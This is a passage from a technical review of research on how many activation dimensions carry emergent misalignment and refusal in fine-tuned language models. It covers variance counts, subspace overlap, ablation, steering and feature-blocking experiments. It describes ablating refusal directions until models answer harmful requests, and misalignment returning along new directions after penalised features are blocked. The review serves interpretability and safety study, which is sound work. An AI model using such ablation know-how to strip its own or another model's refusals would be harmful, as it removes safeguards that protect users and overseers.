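Subtracting the average first can affect the count more than the choice of threshold does. Suppose the answers in the first example also share an average activation with a squared length of 90, perpendicular to the four components. Without the subtraction, the spectrum becomes 90, 6, 2, 1, 1. Reaching 90% of the total then takes one component instead of three, and the participation ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.2.

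Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, found a gap of this kind in real models. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracted the activation of a pretrained model from that of its instruction-tuned version, which has learned to refuse such requests. Reaching 95% of the total took 12 components in Llama-3.1-8B, 17 in Gemma-2-9B and 16 in Qwen-2.5-7B when the average shift was left in, and 78, 76 and 80 when it was subtracted. Both sets of numbers are correct. They differ because most of the shift is the same for every request, and the rest is spread over many directions.

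Subtracting the average can therefore remove the misalignment signal the researcher is looking for. The mean-difference direction is a difference between averages, so it captures a shift that all misaligned answers share, but a spectrum computed on those answers after centring does not. Without centring, the spectrum also reflects everything that misaligned answers have in common with any other text.

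### Ten components in vision-language agents

The best-known variance count for emergent misalignment comes from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. Idhant Gulati and Shivam Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images and text, on 1,500 photographs of faces, each paired with a question and a racially stereotyped answer. They then asked the model about unrelated images, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse answers. Gulati and Raval averaged the worst of three scores for each question instead of computing the usual misalignment rate. This average rose from 39 at LoRA rank 8 to 71 at rank 256, compared with about 1 for the original model.

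To count dimensions, they decomposed the final-token activations for misaligned answers from the fine-tuned models, 2,560 samples in all. The top ten components explained 60 to 70% of the variance. They chose ten because the curve of explained variance bends there, and concluded that the harmful behaviour occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

By the usual thresholds, ten components are too few to describe these activations, since they leave out 30 to 40% of the variance. Their combined share also doesn't determine how evenly the variance is spread among them. If they hold 65% and the rest is spread thinly, the participation ratio is about 24 when the ten share the 65% equally, but about 3 when the first holds 56% and the other nine hold 1% each. The published formula also doesn't subtract the average activation, so the components may partly describe what the answers have in common rather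 than only how they differ.

A more worrying problem is that the result hardly depends on how misaligned the model is. Gulati and Raval report a low-dimensional subspace at every LoRA rank, though the misalignment score nearly doubled from the smallest rank to the largest. This could mean that greater misalignment uses the same directions. The same result would also be expected if the spectrum mostly reflected the questions, the images and the model's way of answering, which stay the same across ranks.

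Results from the image encoder give a reason to suspect the second explanation. Gulati and Raval found fewer than five dominant dimensions in the encoder and 10 to 15 in the language layers, and they call both misalignment subspaces. But the encoder converts each image into a fixed set of tokens before the language model processes the question, so its activations cannot depend on the model's answer. Fine-tuning may have changed how the encoder represents images, but most of the variation between its activations presumably comes from the images themselves.

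### The missing benign spectrum

Gulati and Raval collected activations from the original model as well, but they report the decomposition only for misaligned answers from fine-tuned models. Without a spectrum for the original model, or for one fine-tuned on the matching harmless answers, the 60 to 70% figure has no baseline. If harmless answers to the same questions also had about 65% of their variance in ten components, the result would describe activations in Gemma3-4B generally and would not be specific to misalignment.

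Nakamura's measurements suggest that low dimensionality may not be specific to misalignment, although they concern safety training, not harmful fine-tuning. On 200 harmless factual questions, the shift from the pretrained to the instruction-tuned model needed roughly 24 components in Llama, 34 in Gemma and 18 in Qwen to reach 95% of the variance, compared with 12, 17 and 16 for harmful requests. All of these counts are under 1% of the 3,584 or more available dimensions. Contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English against French or questions against statements, also had low counts, about two to three times the safety figure. Low dimensionality is normal when a model represents a concept along a few directions, so finding it for misalignment is weak evidence of anything specific.

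Formatting can distort the comparison too. In Nakamura's naive version, the instruction-tuned model received each request with its chat markers and the pretrained model received plain text, as is common. This gave two to four times as many components as when both models received the same formatted text. An organism and the chat model it started from normally share a format, so most studies of emergent misalignment avoid this error, but the counts they attribute to misalignment still include other things that changed at the same time.

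Decomposing the shift in activations caused by fine-tuning, instead of the raw activations, can remove the questions' own content. Zhang and colleagues did this for three versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code. They recorded activations on prompts without answers and subtracted the pre-fine-tuning values from the post-fine-tuning ones. They then used the average shift on training prompts and the leading components of those shifts to reconstruct the shifts on unrelated evaluation prompts.

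At the last token of the prompt, the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and true shifts rose steadily as the number of components increased from 1 to 128, reaching about 0.7 to 0.9. A random 128-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream would give about 0.16 without the average training shift, so the shifts on training and evaluation prompts clearly have related directions. They don't all share a single direction, because then the average training shift would have been enough and adding components would have helped little.

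Fine-tuning shifted activations in more similar ways for prompts that already resembled the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each evaluation prompt's activation lay in the leading components of the training prompts. In layer 32, about halfway through the model, a curve fitted to this measure explained 84% of the variation in how well they could reconstruct the shift, compared with 3% when they used random directions. It explained only 26% in the last layer. The analysis can't separate misalignment from other effects of fine-tuning, because all three models learned from harmful data. Some of the 128 components may encode a change of tone or a habit of answering with code.

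### Measuring overlap

Comparing two subspaces takes one more definition. Let *A* and *B* be subspaces of the same dimension *k*, spanned by perpendicular unit vectors *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ and *b*₁, …, *b*ₖ. Their overlap is

(1/*k*) × (the sum of (*a*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ)² over all pairs *i*, *j*).

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles between them, and these cosines are the singular values of the matrix of dot products *a*ᵢ · *b*ⱼ. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses these angles to compare weight updates. An angle near 0° corresponds to a direction that both updates share, and an angle near 90° to a direction in one update that is nearly absent from the other.

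An overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance. The squared components of a unit vector along *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so on average 1/*d* of its squared length lies along a random axis and *k*/*d* lies within a random *k*-dimensional subspace. Two random *k*-dimensional subspaces therefore have an expected overlap of *k*/*d*.

In three dimensions, the plane spanned by the first and second axes and the plane spanned by the first and third share one axis, and their overlap is 0.5. This is the lowest overlap two planes in three dimensions can have, and it is below the 2/3 expected for two random planes. In a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, two random four-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, and almost any relationship between two such subspaces will produce a higher value.

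### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf used overlap to test whether the original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has one representation of a bad character that it uses across several subjects. For each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code), the model first answered 12 questions under a neutral system prompt that mentioned no speaker. It then read each answer after a reckless system prompt and after a careful one, using one of 12 differently worded pairs of prompts. As with the method described earlier, this gave one difference vector for each answer and layer.

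Nadaf averaged the difference over the answer's tokens at each of 24 middle layers, which gives 12 × 24 = 288 vectors per subject. He kept the top four singular directions as that subject's persona subspace. Stacking the four subspaces gives 16 directions, and the top eight of these form the shared core.

Nadaf fixed the ranks of four and eight before the run so that subspaces for different contrasts would be comparable. They are not estimates of how many dimensions a bad character has. If anything, that number appears to be below four per subject. Nadaf computed the stable rank of each subject's difference vectors, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one. It was between 2.0 and 2.3, so the first direction alone accounts for 43 to 50% of that sum.

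The average overlap between the persona subspaces of different subjects was 0.513, about 657 times the random expectation. It ranged from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sport, so no single pair produces the result. The overlap is an average squared cosine, so 0.513 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. It would be about the same whether four directions each sat at 45 degrees to their counterparts or two matched and two were unrelated.

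Nadaf also reports that the shared core captures between 89% (code) and 94% (sport) of each subject's subspace. The paper's random expectation, again 0.00078, is too low here because the core is computed from the same subspaces it is compared with. Four unrelated subspaces would give 16 nearly perpendicular directions of equal weight, and any eight of them would capture half of the total. The core therefore still captures much more than chance, but chance is about 50%, so the difference is not a factor of a thousand.

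### Persona, style and topic

A random subspace is also a weak comparison for the overlap of 0.513, because any contrast between system prompts seems to produce an overlap hundreds of times the random expectation. Nadaf built two control contrasts in the same way, one varying the style of the system prompt (for example, formal against casual) and the other varying its topic. Across the four subjects, the style subspaces overlapped each other at 0.801, more than the persona subspaces did, and the topic subspaces overlapped at 0.455. The persona subspaces overlapped more than the topic subspaces by a statistically reliable but modest margin.

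Nadaf argues that comparing these numbers is misleading, because formal and casual registers look much the same in medicine and in code, and any contrast that hardly depends on the subject will give overlapping subspaces across subjects, whatever it represents. This argument is reasonable, but it also weakens the comparison with random subspaces, since any such contrast would overlap more than random subspaces do.

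A better test is whether the persona core is distinct from the style core. Nadaf measured the overlap between these two eight-dimensional subspaces as 0.182, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The two are still related, since the overlap expected at random is only 8/5,120, or 0.0016. The persona core's overlap with the topic core was 0.097. Before the run, Nadaf had decided that an overlap above 0.30 would mean persona did not count as a separate object.

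The 82% figure weights all eight directions equally. An overlap of 0.182 is equivalent to about one and a half fully shared directions (8 × 0.182 = 1.46), and Nadaf notes that only the first one or two of the eight cosines are appreciable. The overlap statistic doesn't measure how much each direction affects the model's behaviour. If the shared directions matter most, a large part of the functional persona subspace could be stylistic even though most of its dimensions are not.

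The subspace also captures more than recklessness. A version that Nadaf computed separately for three layers had an average cosine of 0.565 with the direction that represents the model's default assistant character, so some of the difference between a reckless speaker and a careful one may be distance from the usual assistant. Nadaf extracted everything from an instruction-tuned model, so it is unclear whether the structure comes from pretraining or from instruction tuning.

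These results show that, in one model, the same few directions distinguish reckless from careful speakers across unrelated subjects. The evidence that these directions affect the model's answers comes instead from the steering and ablation experiments with the same subspace.

### Curvature in weight space

Nadaf also reports a participation ratio of 3.55. This ratio measures curvature in weight space rather than variance, so it is not a count of misalignment dimensions in the residual stream.

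Nadaf built an eight-dimensional "write core" from the weight updates of three published organisms, one for each of the medical, financial and sports datasets. Nadaf took the four strongest output directions from each update, stacked them and kept the top eight. Unlike the persona core, the write core requires organisms that are already fine-tuned.

To measure curvature, Nadaf moved the original model's weights a small distance ε along one of the eight directions and computed how much its next-token predictions changed. The change grows as *c*ε², where a larger *c* means a stiffer direction, one in which a small step changes the predictions more. Putting the eight curvatures into the participation-ratio formula in place of the variances gives a number between 1 and 8. A random core of the same size scored 7.12, so its curvature was almost evenly spread, while the write core scored 3.55.

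A low participation ratio could mean that a few directions are very stiff or that some have no effect. Nadaf ruled out the second possibility because each of the eight directions was stiffer than the random direction of the same rank, and the total curvature was about seven times the random core's. Nadaf also found no sign of a flat direction, along which the change would grow more slowly than ε². A flat direction would have explained why fine-tuning moves so easily towards general misalignment, since moving along it would hardly affect the model's ordinary predictions.

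The value of 3.55 means that the organisms write along directions to which the model's predictions are unusually sensitive, and that this sensitivity is concentrated in a few of them. It is not a count of misalignment directions, because the curvature measures any change in predictions, harmful or not. Training on harmless data might also favour stiff directions, and Nadaf lists a write core from benign fine-tunes among the controls not run.

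Domingues and colleagues also report an effective dimensionality in their benchmark, but for shifts in its eight behaviour scores. It measures how much behaviours such as deception and sycophancy rise together after fine-tuning. Its maximum is eight, and it can be low even when a model's activations change along many directions.

### Shared subspaces among weight updates

If different harmful datasets produced weight updates in the same small subspace, that would be further reason to think emergent misalignment has few dimensions. There is some evidence that they do. Nadaf cites Arturi and colleagues (2025) as finding that different narrow tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces of the parameters. Nadaf's own fine-tuning updates were also concentrated about a hundredfold in the write core, although a core built from harmful updates would naturally capture other harmful updates well.

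The meaning of an overlap between updates depends on which side of the weight matrix is compared. In a rank-1 update *s b a*ᵀ, the output direction *b* is the left singular vector and the input direction *a* is the right. Updates with similar right singular vectors respond to the same inputs, and updates with similar left singular vectors write the same outputs. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* compares updates on the right side, whereas Nadaf's write core is a subspace on the left side. Updates could be similar on one side and differ on the other, so overlap figures are comparable only if they use the same side.

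The shared subspace in the weights also need not match the shared subspace in the activations. Only 0.3% of an organism's weight change lay in Nadaf's persona subspace, about as much as in a random subspace of the same size. This fits the earlier example in which later layers turned a change in one direction into changes in several others. An update can write elsewhere in the residual stream and still shift the persona activations in later layers. Nadaf interprets the persona core and the write core as two sides of one structure, but acknowledges that nobody has measured the overlap between them.

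Updates shared across models also do not necessarily encode misalignment. Models that learn to give confident advice in a chat format will change in similar ways even if the advice is good. As with activations, the overlap between harmful updates and matched harmless ones still needs to be measured.

### Why variance is a poor guide to cause

An invented example shows that a direction's variance can be a poor guide to its causal importance. In a set of 200 answers, half are misaligned, and medicine is the subject of half of the aligned answers and half of the misaligned ones. Along a direction *t*, the activation is 10 for answers about medicine and −10 for all others. Along a perpendicular direction *m*, the activation is 1 for misaligned answers and 0 for aligned ones. The model misbehaves whenever its activation along *m* exceeds 0.5.

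The variance along *t* is 100 and the variance along *m* is 0.25. The first principal component is *t*, which accounts for 99.75% of the total variance, so both the threshold count and the participation ratio give one dimension. But ablating *t* fixes none of the misaligned answers, whereas ablating *m* fixes them all. Analysing only the 100 misaligned answers would be even worse. They all have an activation of 1 along *m*, so the variance along *m* is zero after centring and no threshold would include it. The mean-difference direction is *m*, because the effect of *t* cancels out between the two groups.

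The example works because later layers are not equally sensitive to every direction. A later layer multiplies the residual stream by its own weights, which can amplify a small activation along one direction and suppress a large one along another. The variance along a direction depends on the outputs of earlier layers, so it does not measure how strongly that direction affects the later ones.

Nakamura tested the difference on refusal in the three instruction-tuned models by ablating the leading components of the shift described above across a band of layers. He measured the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused, as judged by a list of keywords. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 97%. Ablating the first component alone lowered this to 84%, but ablating the second alone gave 99%, although the second explains more of the shift than any later component. The effect also did not grow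 steadily with the number of components ablated. Refusal was 80% after ablating the top three and 92% after the top five, and it collapsed only when Nakamura ablated more than five. With 100 requests, differences of a few points are noise, but the rise from 80% to 92% is probably too large to be noise.

The three models illustrate the same point. For each one, the table compares the number of components that explain 95% of the shift, without centring, with the number that Nakamura had to ablate before refusal almost disappeared.

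| Model | Components for 95% of the shift | Components ablated before refusal collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 20, over a wider band of layers |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | about 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 1 |

Gemma has the highest variance count and needs the fewest ablations, while Llama has the lowest variance count and needs the most ablations. Three models are too few to conclude that the two counts are inversely related, but they are enough to show that one does not predict the other.

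Nakamura also built a case in which the variance counts were equal by design. A small network with 128 hidden units learned to return a safe answer in one corner of its input space, and a training penalty spread the resulting shift over many directions. At two penalty strengths, about 40% of the dimensions accounted for 95% of the shift's variance. Ablating the top 40 components left the network fully compliant at the weaker strength and cut compliance to 10% at the stronger one. Nakamura therefore recommends measuring behaviour while ablating progressively more components, and warns against inferring a direction's importance from its rank by variance.

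## Searching for further directions after the first is removed

Nakamura advises measuring behaviour while ablating more and more components, but does not specify which components to choose. Variance is a poor guide, so the usual alternative is to estimate each new direction from the misbehaviour that remains after the previous ablation. The removal count is the number of directions needed to remove the misbehaviour this way.

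1. Sample answers from the organism, have a judge score them, and compute the mean-difference direction *d*₁.
2. Ablate *d*₁ at every layer and token while the organism answers the questions again, and measure the misalignment rate.
3. Compute a new mean-difference direction *d*₂ from the answers that are still misaligned, using the activations of the ablated organism.
4. Ablate *d*₁ and *d*₂ together, measure the rate again, and continue in the same way until the rate meets a stopping rule.

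After *k* rounds, the ablation changes *h* to

*h* − (*h* · *d*₁)*d*₁ − … − (*h* · *d*ₖ)*d*ₖ.

Each new direction is automatically perpendicular to the earlier ones, because the ablated activations, and therefore their averages, have no component along *d*₁.

Step 3 needs new answers, or at least a new selection of them. If *v* is the original difference between the two averages, then ablating *d*₁ = *v*/‖*v*‖ changes *v* to *v* − (*v* · *d*₁)*d*₁, which is zero. A researcher who reused the original two groups of answers would therefore find no second direction at that layer, whatever the model's structure.

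### Stopping rules and controls

A reasonable rule is to stop at the smallest *k* for which the misalignment rate is statistically indistinguishable from that of the original model, or of a model fine-tuned the same way on harmless data. The model's answers must also remain coherent. A model that writes nonsense has a low misalignment rate when the rate is calculated over all answers, so ablating enough directions will eventually appear to work.

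The random control is to ablate *k* random directions and check that the rate does not change. This control is lenient because a random direction probably carries much less of an activation's squared length than a direction the model uses, so ablating it disturbs the model less. Nadaf acknowledges not running a control that removes an equal share of the residual stream.

Each successful ablation also leaves fewer misaligned answers for estimating the next direction. Drake and Eberstadt sampled 800 answers per condition. After one ablation, their medical organism's misalignment rate was 9.8%, which leaves about 78 misaligned answers for a second round. A rate of 3.1% would leave about 25, fewer than the 38 in the smallest set from which they estimated a direction.

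The procedure resembles iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020) and which Nadaf credits as the original method for projecting out a concept's subspace. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute, such as gender, from a model's internal representation, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and trains another classifier on what remains. It stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing, whereas the procedure for misalignment stops based on the model's behaviour. A model may represent information it never acts on, so the number of directions that predict misaligned answers could be much larger than the removal count.

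### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Suppose the search returns two directions, each of which lowers the misalignment rate. It is tempting to conclude that the organism has two separate mechanisms because the directions are perpendicular. Within a single layer there is some basis for this. If *r* and *v* are perpendicular, then

*r* · (*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*) = *r* · *h*,

so ablating *v* does not change the activation along *r*. But, as with the rank-1 adapter, later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another.

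For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, with *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1). At layer 10, a misaligned answer has the activation (1, 0). A neuron in layer 11 adds twice the amount by which the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 to the second, so the activation becomes (1, 1). If a researcher ablates *u* at layer 10, the activation is (0, 0), the neuron does not fire, and the activation along *v* after layer 11 is 0 instead of 1, even though *u* and *v* are perpendicular. Someone who recorded activations only after layer 11 would see two directions that mark misaligned answers, but the activation along *u* causes the activation along *v*.

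Later layers can also compensate for the ablation. Earlier interpretability work found backup circuits, components that take over when another component fails. If ablating *u* makes a backup component write along *v*, the second round of the search will return *v* even though the intact organism never used *v*.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether such interactions occur in practice. They found a second refusal direction perpendicular to the mean-difference direction. They then ablated one direction at a time and measured the activation along the other at the last token of 128 harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

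### Representational independence

In response, Wollschläger and colleagues define a stricter condition. Let *x* be the activation at some layer in an ordinary run, and let *x*_μ be the activation at the same layer in a run where the direction μ is ablated at every layer. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of those layers,

cos(*x*, λ) = cos(*x*_μ, λ) and cos(*x*, μ) = cos(*x*_λ, μ).

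Two directions are independent if ablating either one leaves the other as strongly present as before, all the way through the network. Independent directions are normally perpendicular, because ablating λ changes the activation along μ by −(*x* · λ)(λ · μ), which is zero only if the directions are perpendicular or the activation along λ is zero. But perpendicular directions are not always independent, as *u* and *v* in the example above show.

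In practice the condition holds only approximately. A cosine divides by the length of *x*, so ablating μ slightly raises the cosine with every other direction, even when nothing else has changed. If 5% of the squared length of *x* lies along μ, the increase is about 2.6%. Wollschläger and colleagues search for directions by numerical optimisation and penalise changes in cosine rather than ruling them out. They measure these changes only at the last token of harmful requests, so two directions that pass could still interact at other tokens or on other text.

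### Several independent directions for refusal

With this penalty, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction independent of the mean-difference direction, then for another independent of both, and so on. They scored each direction by ablating it and measuring the share of harmful requests that the model then answered. Several successive directions scored well above a random vector, but the effect weakened as the search went on.

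Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that the decline may occur because the model has only a limited number of independent refusal directions, or because each round is harder to optimise than the last, since the new direction has to be independent of every earlier one. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, so the point at which the search stops working is not a reliable estimate of the number of directions.

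They also ablated the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The share of harmful requests answered rose with each added direction and passed the mean-difference baseline at four, with smaller gains after that. Ablating several mean-difference directions from different layers did no better than ablating one. So, at least in this small model, the independent directions are not just several estimates of the same thing, and the mean-difference direction does not capture everything behind refusal.

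Directions found by optimisation may exploit a quirk of the network that no ordinary text would trigger. However, Wollschläger and colleagues found that some inputs lower the activation along the first independent direction without any intervention, and that these inputs weaken refusal about as much as ablating the direction does. They also acknowledge that optimising all the directions on the same target answers may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

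They note that the method extends to other concepts if one changes the optimisation targets. Misalignment would be harder because a misaligned answer may start out harmless, while a refusal is usually recognisable from its first few words. Short target texts are therefore unlikely to capture misalignment as well as they capture refusal.

### Ablating directions in a finished organism

Misalignment experiments have carried out parts of the iterative search. Drake and Eberstadt completed the first round on their Qwen2.5-32B medical organism. Ablating its mean-difference direction in a band of layers removed about half of the misalignment. Ablating it at every layer removed 86%, leaving a rate of 3.1%. Some of the extra reduction may come from lost coherence, since incoherent answers count as not misaligned.

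The stopping rule would probably not have ended the search there. The same model had a rate of 1.0% after fine-tuning on good medical advice. With 800 answers per condition, the gap between 3.1% and 1.0% is larger than sampling error would usually produce. A second round would start with the remaining gap of about two percentage points, which is small compared with what the first direction removed.

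Drake and Eberstadt also ablated a direction taken from a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code, but this did not remove the medical organism's misalignment. A removal count therefore depends on which model the ablated directions come from. Starting the search with another organism's direction could make the number of dimensions look larger than it is.

Nadaf ablated more dimensions than Drake and Eberstadt but removed less misalignment. The 36% reduction mentioned earlier, in a finished 14-billion-parameter organism, came from ablating a four-dimensional subspace at each of three layers. A random control made almost no difference (−1.6%). Nadaf took the subspace from the original model before any harmful fine-tuning, whereas Drake and Eberstadt took their direction from the organism itself. The experiments also differ in model size, training method and questions, so the comparison is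 loose, but it suggests that the source of the directions and the choice of layers matter at least as much as the number of directions.

### Ablating directions during training

Ablating a subspace throughout fine-tuning instead tests whether training can produce misalignment without that subspace. In Nadaf's version of this experiment, described earlier, it could not. The unablated organism gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of questions, and the ablated one gave none. Coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so incoherent text does not explain the drop in misaligned answers.

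The subspace overlaps with the direction that represents the model's default assistant character, so Nadaf also checked whether the ablation worked by damaging that character. Removing the overlap before ablating left the misalignment rate at 0.0%.

Nadaf measures adherence to the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale as misalignment, though with a different threshold and different questions. Anything that makes all answers more aligned will therefore lower adherence, so the loss of the narrow behaviour is not quite independent evidence of damage.

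Removing the same subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect on misalignment in Nadaf's experiment. Preventing two sets of output matrices from changing along the subspace left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction, and the organism still mostly learned the narrow behaviour (82% adherence). Later layers can presumably restore the activation along the subspace from what the weights write outside it, as in the two-coordinate example.

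Ablating directions during fine-tuning can also reduce misalignment from insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues (2025) did this and then evaluated the models without the ablation. Misalignment fell about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

### Why steering away can backfire

Steering away from the misalignment direction during training roughly doubled the misalignment rate of Drake and Eberstadt's 7-billion-parameter medical organism, and stronger steering raised it further. In one of the three training runs, the rate was 24.0% without steering, 37.8% at a strength of 2 and 51.2% at a strength of 4.

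Steering and ablation during training can have opposite effects. Suppose the training data are easiest to fit with an activation of 1 along the direction *d*. If steering subtracts 2 at every step, the weights have to write 3 to reach 1. When the researcher turns the steering off, the activation is 3, and the model is more misaligned than if it had trained without steering. Ablation sets the activation to zero whatever the weights write, so writing more along *d* at that layer does not reduce the loss.

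Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction helps when general misalignment is a shortcut for a task like insecure code, and hurts when it is part of how the model learns openly harmful advice. The evidence fits a simpler explanation, that the effect depends on whether the direction is subtracted or ablated by projection. When Nadaf ablated the subspace during training on harmful advice, misalignment disappeared. Nadaf also reports that Drake and Eberstadt's ablations during training lowered misalignment at two other model sizes.

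### Blocking features with a penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, came closest to an iterative search on misaligned models, but they applied a training penalty to sparse autoencoder features instead of ablating mean-difference directions. They fine-tuned their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with LoRA on incorrect financial advice. A judge rated the model's answers to 29 held-out questions from 1 to 5 for severity of misalignment, and answers rated 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

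To choose features, they compared the original model with a misaligned version at layer 20 of 32 and shortlisted the features whose activation had changed most. They kept those that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one, and ranked them by the size of these effects. The top 20 formed the blocked set. Fine-tuning then minimised

(training loss) + λ × (blocking penalty).

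For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is max(0, *z* − *z*₀)², where *z* is the feature's activation in the model during training and *z*₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. If *z*₀ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.09 when *z* is 0.5 and zero when *z* is 0.1. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the penalty is max(0, *z*₀ − *z*)².

Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned. At λ = 1,000 the rate was 21%, and at λ = 100,000 it was 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with little change in coherence. Blocking the same 20 features also worked for fine-tuning in other subjects. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average across six subjects, and the models still learned most of the narrow behaviour. Blocking 20 random features had no effect,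 and blocking the 20 whose activation had changed most helped only partly.

### Thirteen features and the return of misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of blocked features from 1 to 20. The misalignment rate fell as they blocked more features, with a sharp drop at around 13. Blocking only the three features added between 10 and 13 had a weak effect, so the drop seems to depend on the whole set and not on a few especially important features.

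They interpret this as a sign that a small but non-trivial number of features mediates misalignment. This does not show that misalignment is 13-dimensional, because features in a sparse autoencoder need not be perpendicular, and 13 of them can effectively span fewer than 13 dimensions. The penalty also adds up over features, so a larger set acts more strongly against misalignment as well as covering more directions. Sets of up to 100 features generally reduced misalignment further, although sufficiently large ones also made it harder for the model to learn the narrow task.

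Longer training brought back much of the misalignment. After two passes through the data at λ = 3,000, the misalignment rate was back to about 32%. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations.

One possible explanation is that training changed what the features represent, so blocking them no longer blocked misalignment. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which the researchers take as mild evidence against this explanation. However, good reconstruction does not show that later layers still respond to each feature in the same way.

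Misalignment also returned when the layers after layer 20 were frozen, so its return does not depend on those layers learning to produce it on their own. Replacing the residual stream at layer 20 with the original model's for each new token reduced the misalignment rate to 0% without making answers incoherent, so the cause must pass through layer 20. Because this replaces the entire vector, it does not show how many directions carry the misalignment.

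The remaining explanation is that training had found other directions at layer 20. To test this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their feature search on the model whose misalignment had returned. They found 20 new features that could also induce and reduce misalignment, but their average combined effect was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. When they trained again while blocking features from both searches, misalignment was lower at each stage of training than when they blocked only the original 20.

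This amounts to two rounds of the iterative search, and the decline from 24 to 14 resembles the weakening of successive refusal directions. But the combined set had 100 features, so its size may explain part of the improvement. The model had also trained under the penalty between rounds, so the new features show which directions training can use when others are unavailable. A model organism trained without the penalty may not use them at all.

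Nadaf cites a similar finding by Chen and colleagues (2025), whose penalty on a trait direction failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf's projection, however, still worked after a second pass through the data. It is unclear why only the projection kept working, since penalizing individual features and projecting out a small subspace both leave the rest of the residual stream available.

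### Editing the weights after training

Removing a direction from the weights of a finished model organism would be more practical than ablating it every time the model runs. Nadaf tried three such edits, and none removed the misalignment. Nadaf measured misalignment by comparing the log-probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned answer to the same question. Judging answers that the model generates might have given a different result.

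Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight update that lay in the persona subspace. This had almost no effect on misalignment, unsurprisingly, since hardly any of the update lies there. In another edit, Nadaf tried to remove a general disposition to misbehave while keeping the ability to portray a bad character on request. The edit reduced the ability more than the disposition, but the test was too imprecise to rule out that the two can be separated.

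The remaining edit is the most relevant to counting dimensions. Nadaf projected the subspace out of the matrices that write to the residual stream, then repeated the extraction on the edited model. About 97% of the new subspace lay inside the one the edit was supposed to clear. Some matrix or token embedding must still have been able to write there, because otherwise there would have been nothing left to extract.

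Nadaf also steered the edited model with a vector from the subspace and found that it became misaligned at the same steering strength as the unedited model. Nadaf argues that a successful removal would have required stronger steering. But steering adds the vector directly to the residual stream, bypassing the edited matrices, and later layers process it as before. The test shows that the model still responds to the subspace, but not whether it still writes to the subspace without steering.

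An iterative search should compare each new direction with those already removed. If a second direction lies almost entirely inside the subspace already removed, the first removal failed, and the second direction should not count as another dimension. Ablation at every layer prevents this by construction, but weight edits and ablations at only a few layers do not.

Edits can also appear to succeed because the evaluation is too narrow. Nadaf's edited model showed more misalignment under a trigger prompt, although Nadaf tested this at only one steering strength. A misalignment rate of zero on the standard questions is therefore not enough to end the search if the model misbehaves in other contexts.

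### Three explanations for the remaining misalignment

If some misalignment remains after one direction is ablated, the model may encode misalignment in further dimensions. It could also remain because later layers write the direction back in, or because the researcher estimated the direction poorly.

Later layers probably account for much of the misalignment that remained in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, because ablating the same direction at more layers removed more of it. In Nadaf's finished organism, the ablation covered only three of 48 layers, so the others could have restored the subspace. Recording the activation along the ablated direction in the layers after the ablation would show directly whether it returns.

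A poor estimate is a bigger problem because it can make one direction look like two. Suppose all misaligned answers have an activation of 1 along *m* = (1, 0), and the researcher estimates the direction as *d*₁ = (0.8, 0.6), with cosine 0.8 to *m*. Ablating *d*₁ leaves (0.36, −0.48), so the activation along *m* is still 0.36. If the model misbehaves whenever that activation exceeds 0.3, every answer is still misaligned. The second round finds *d*₂ = (0.6, −0.8), and ablating both directions removes the misalignment. The removal count is therefore two, although ablating *m* alone would have been enough.

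If an estimated direction has a cosine of *c* with the true direction, ablating it leaves a share 1 − *c*² of the activation along the true direction, which is 19% for a cosine of 0.9 and 51% for 0.7. Drake and Eberstadt estimated each of their directions from separate halves of the data and found a reliability of about 0.98, which would leave about 2%. Random error in the estimate is therefore unlikely to explain their remainder. This comparison does not detect systematic error, such as a difference in topic or style between misaligned and aligned answers, because it would affect both halves equally. Systematic error is a greater concern for Nadaf's estimate, because fine-tuning may have produced misalignment along directions that differ somewhat from those in the original model.

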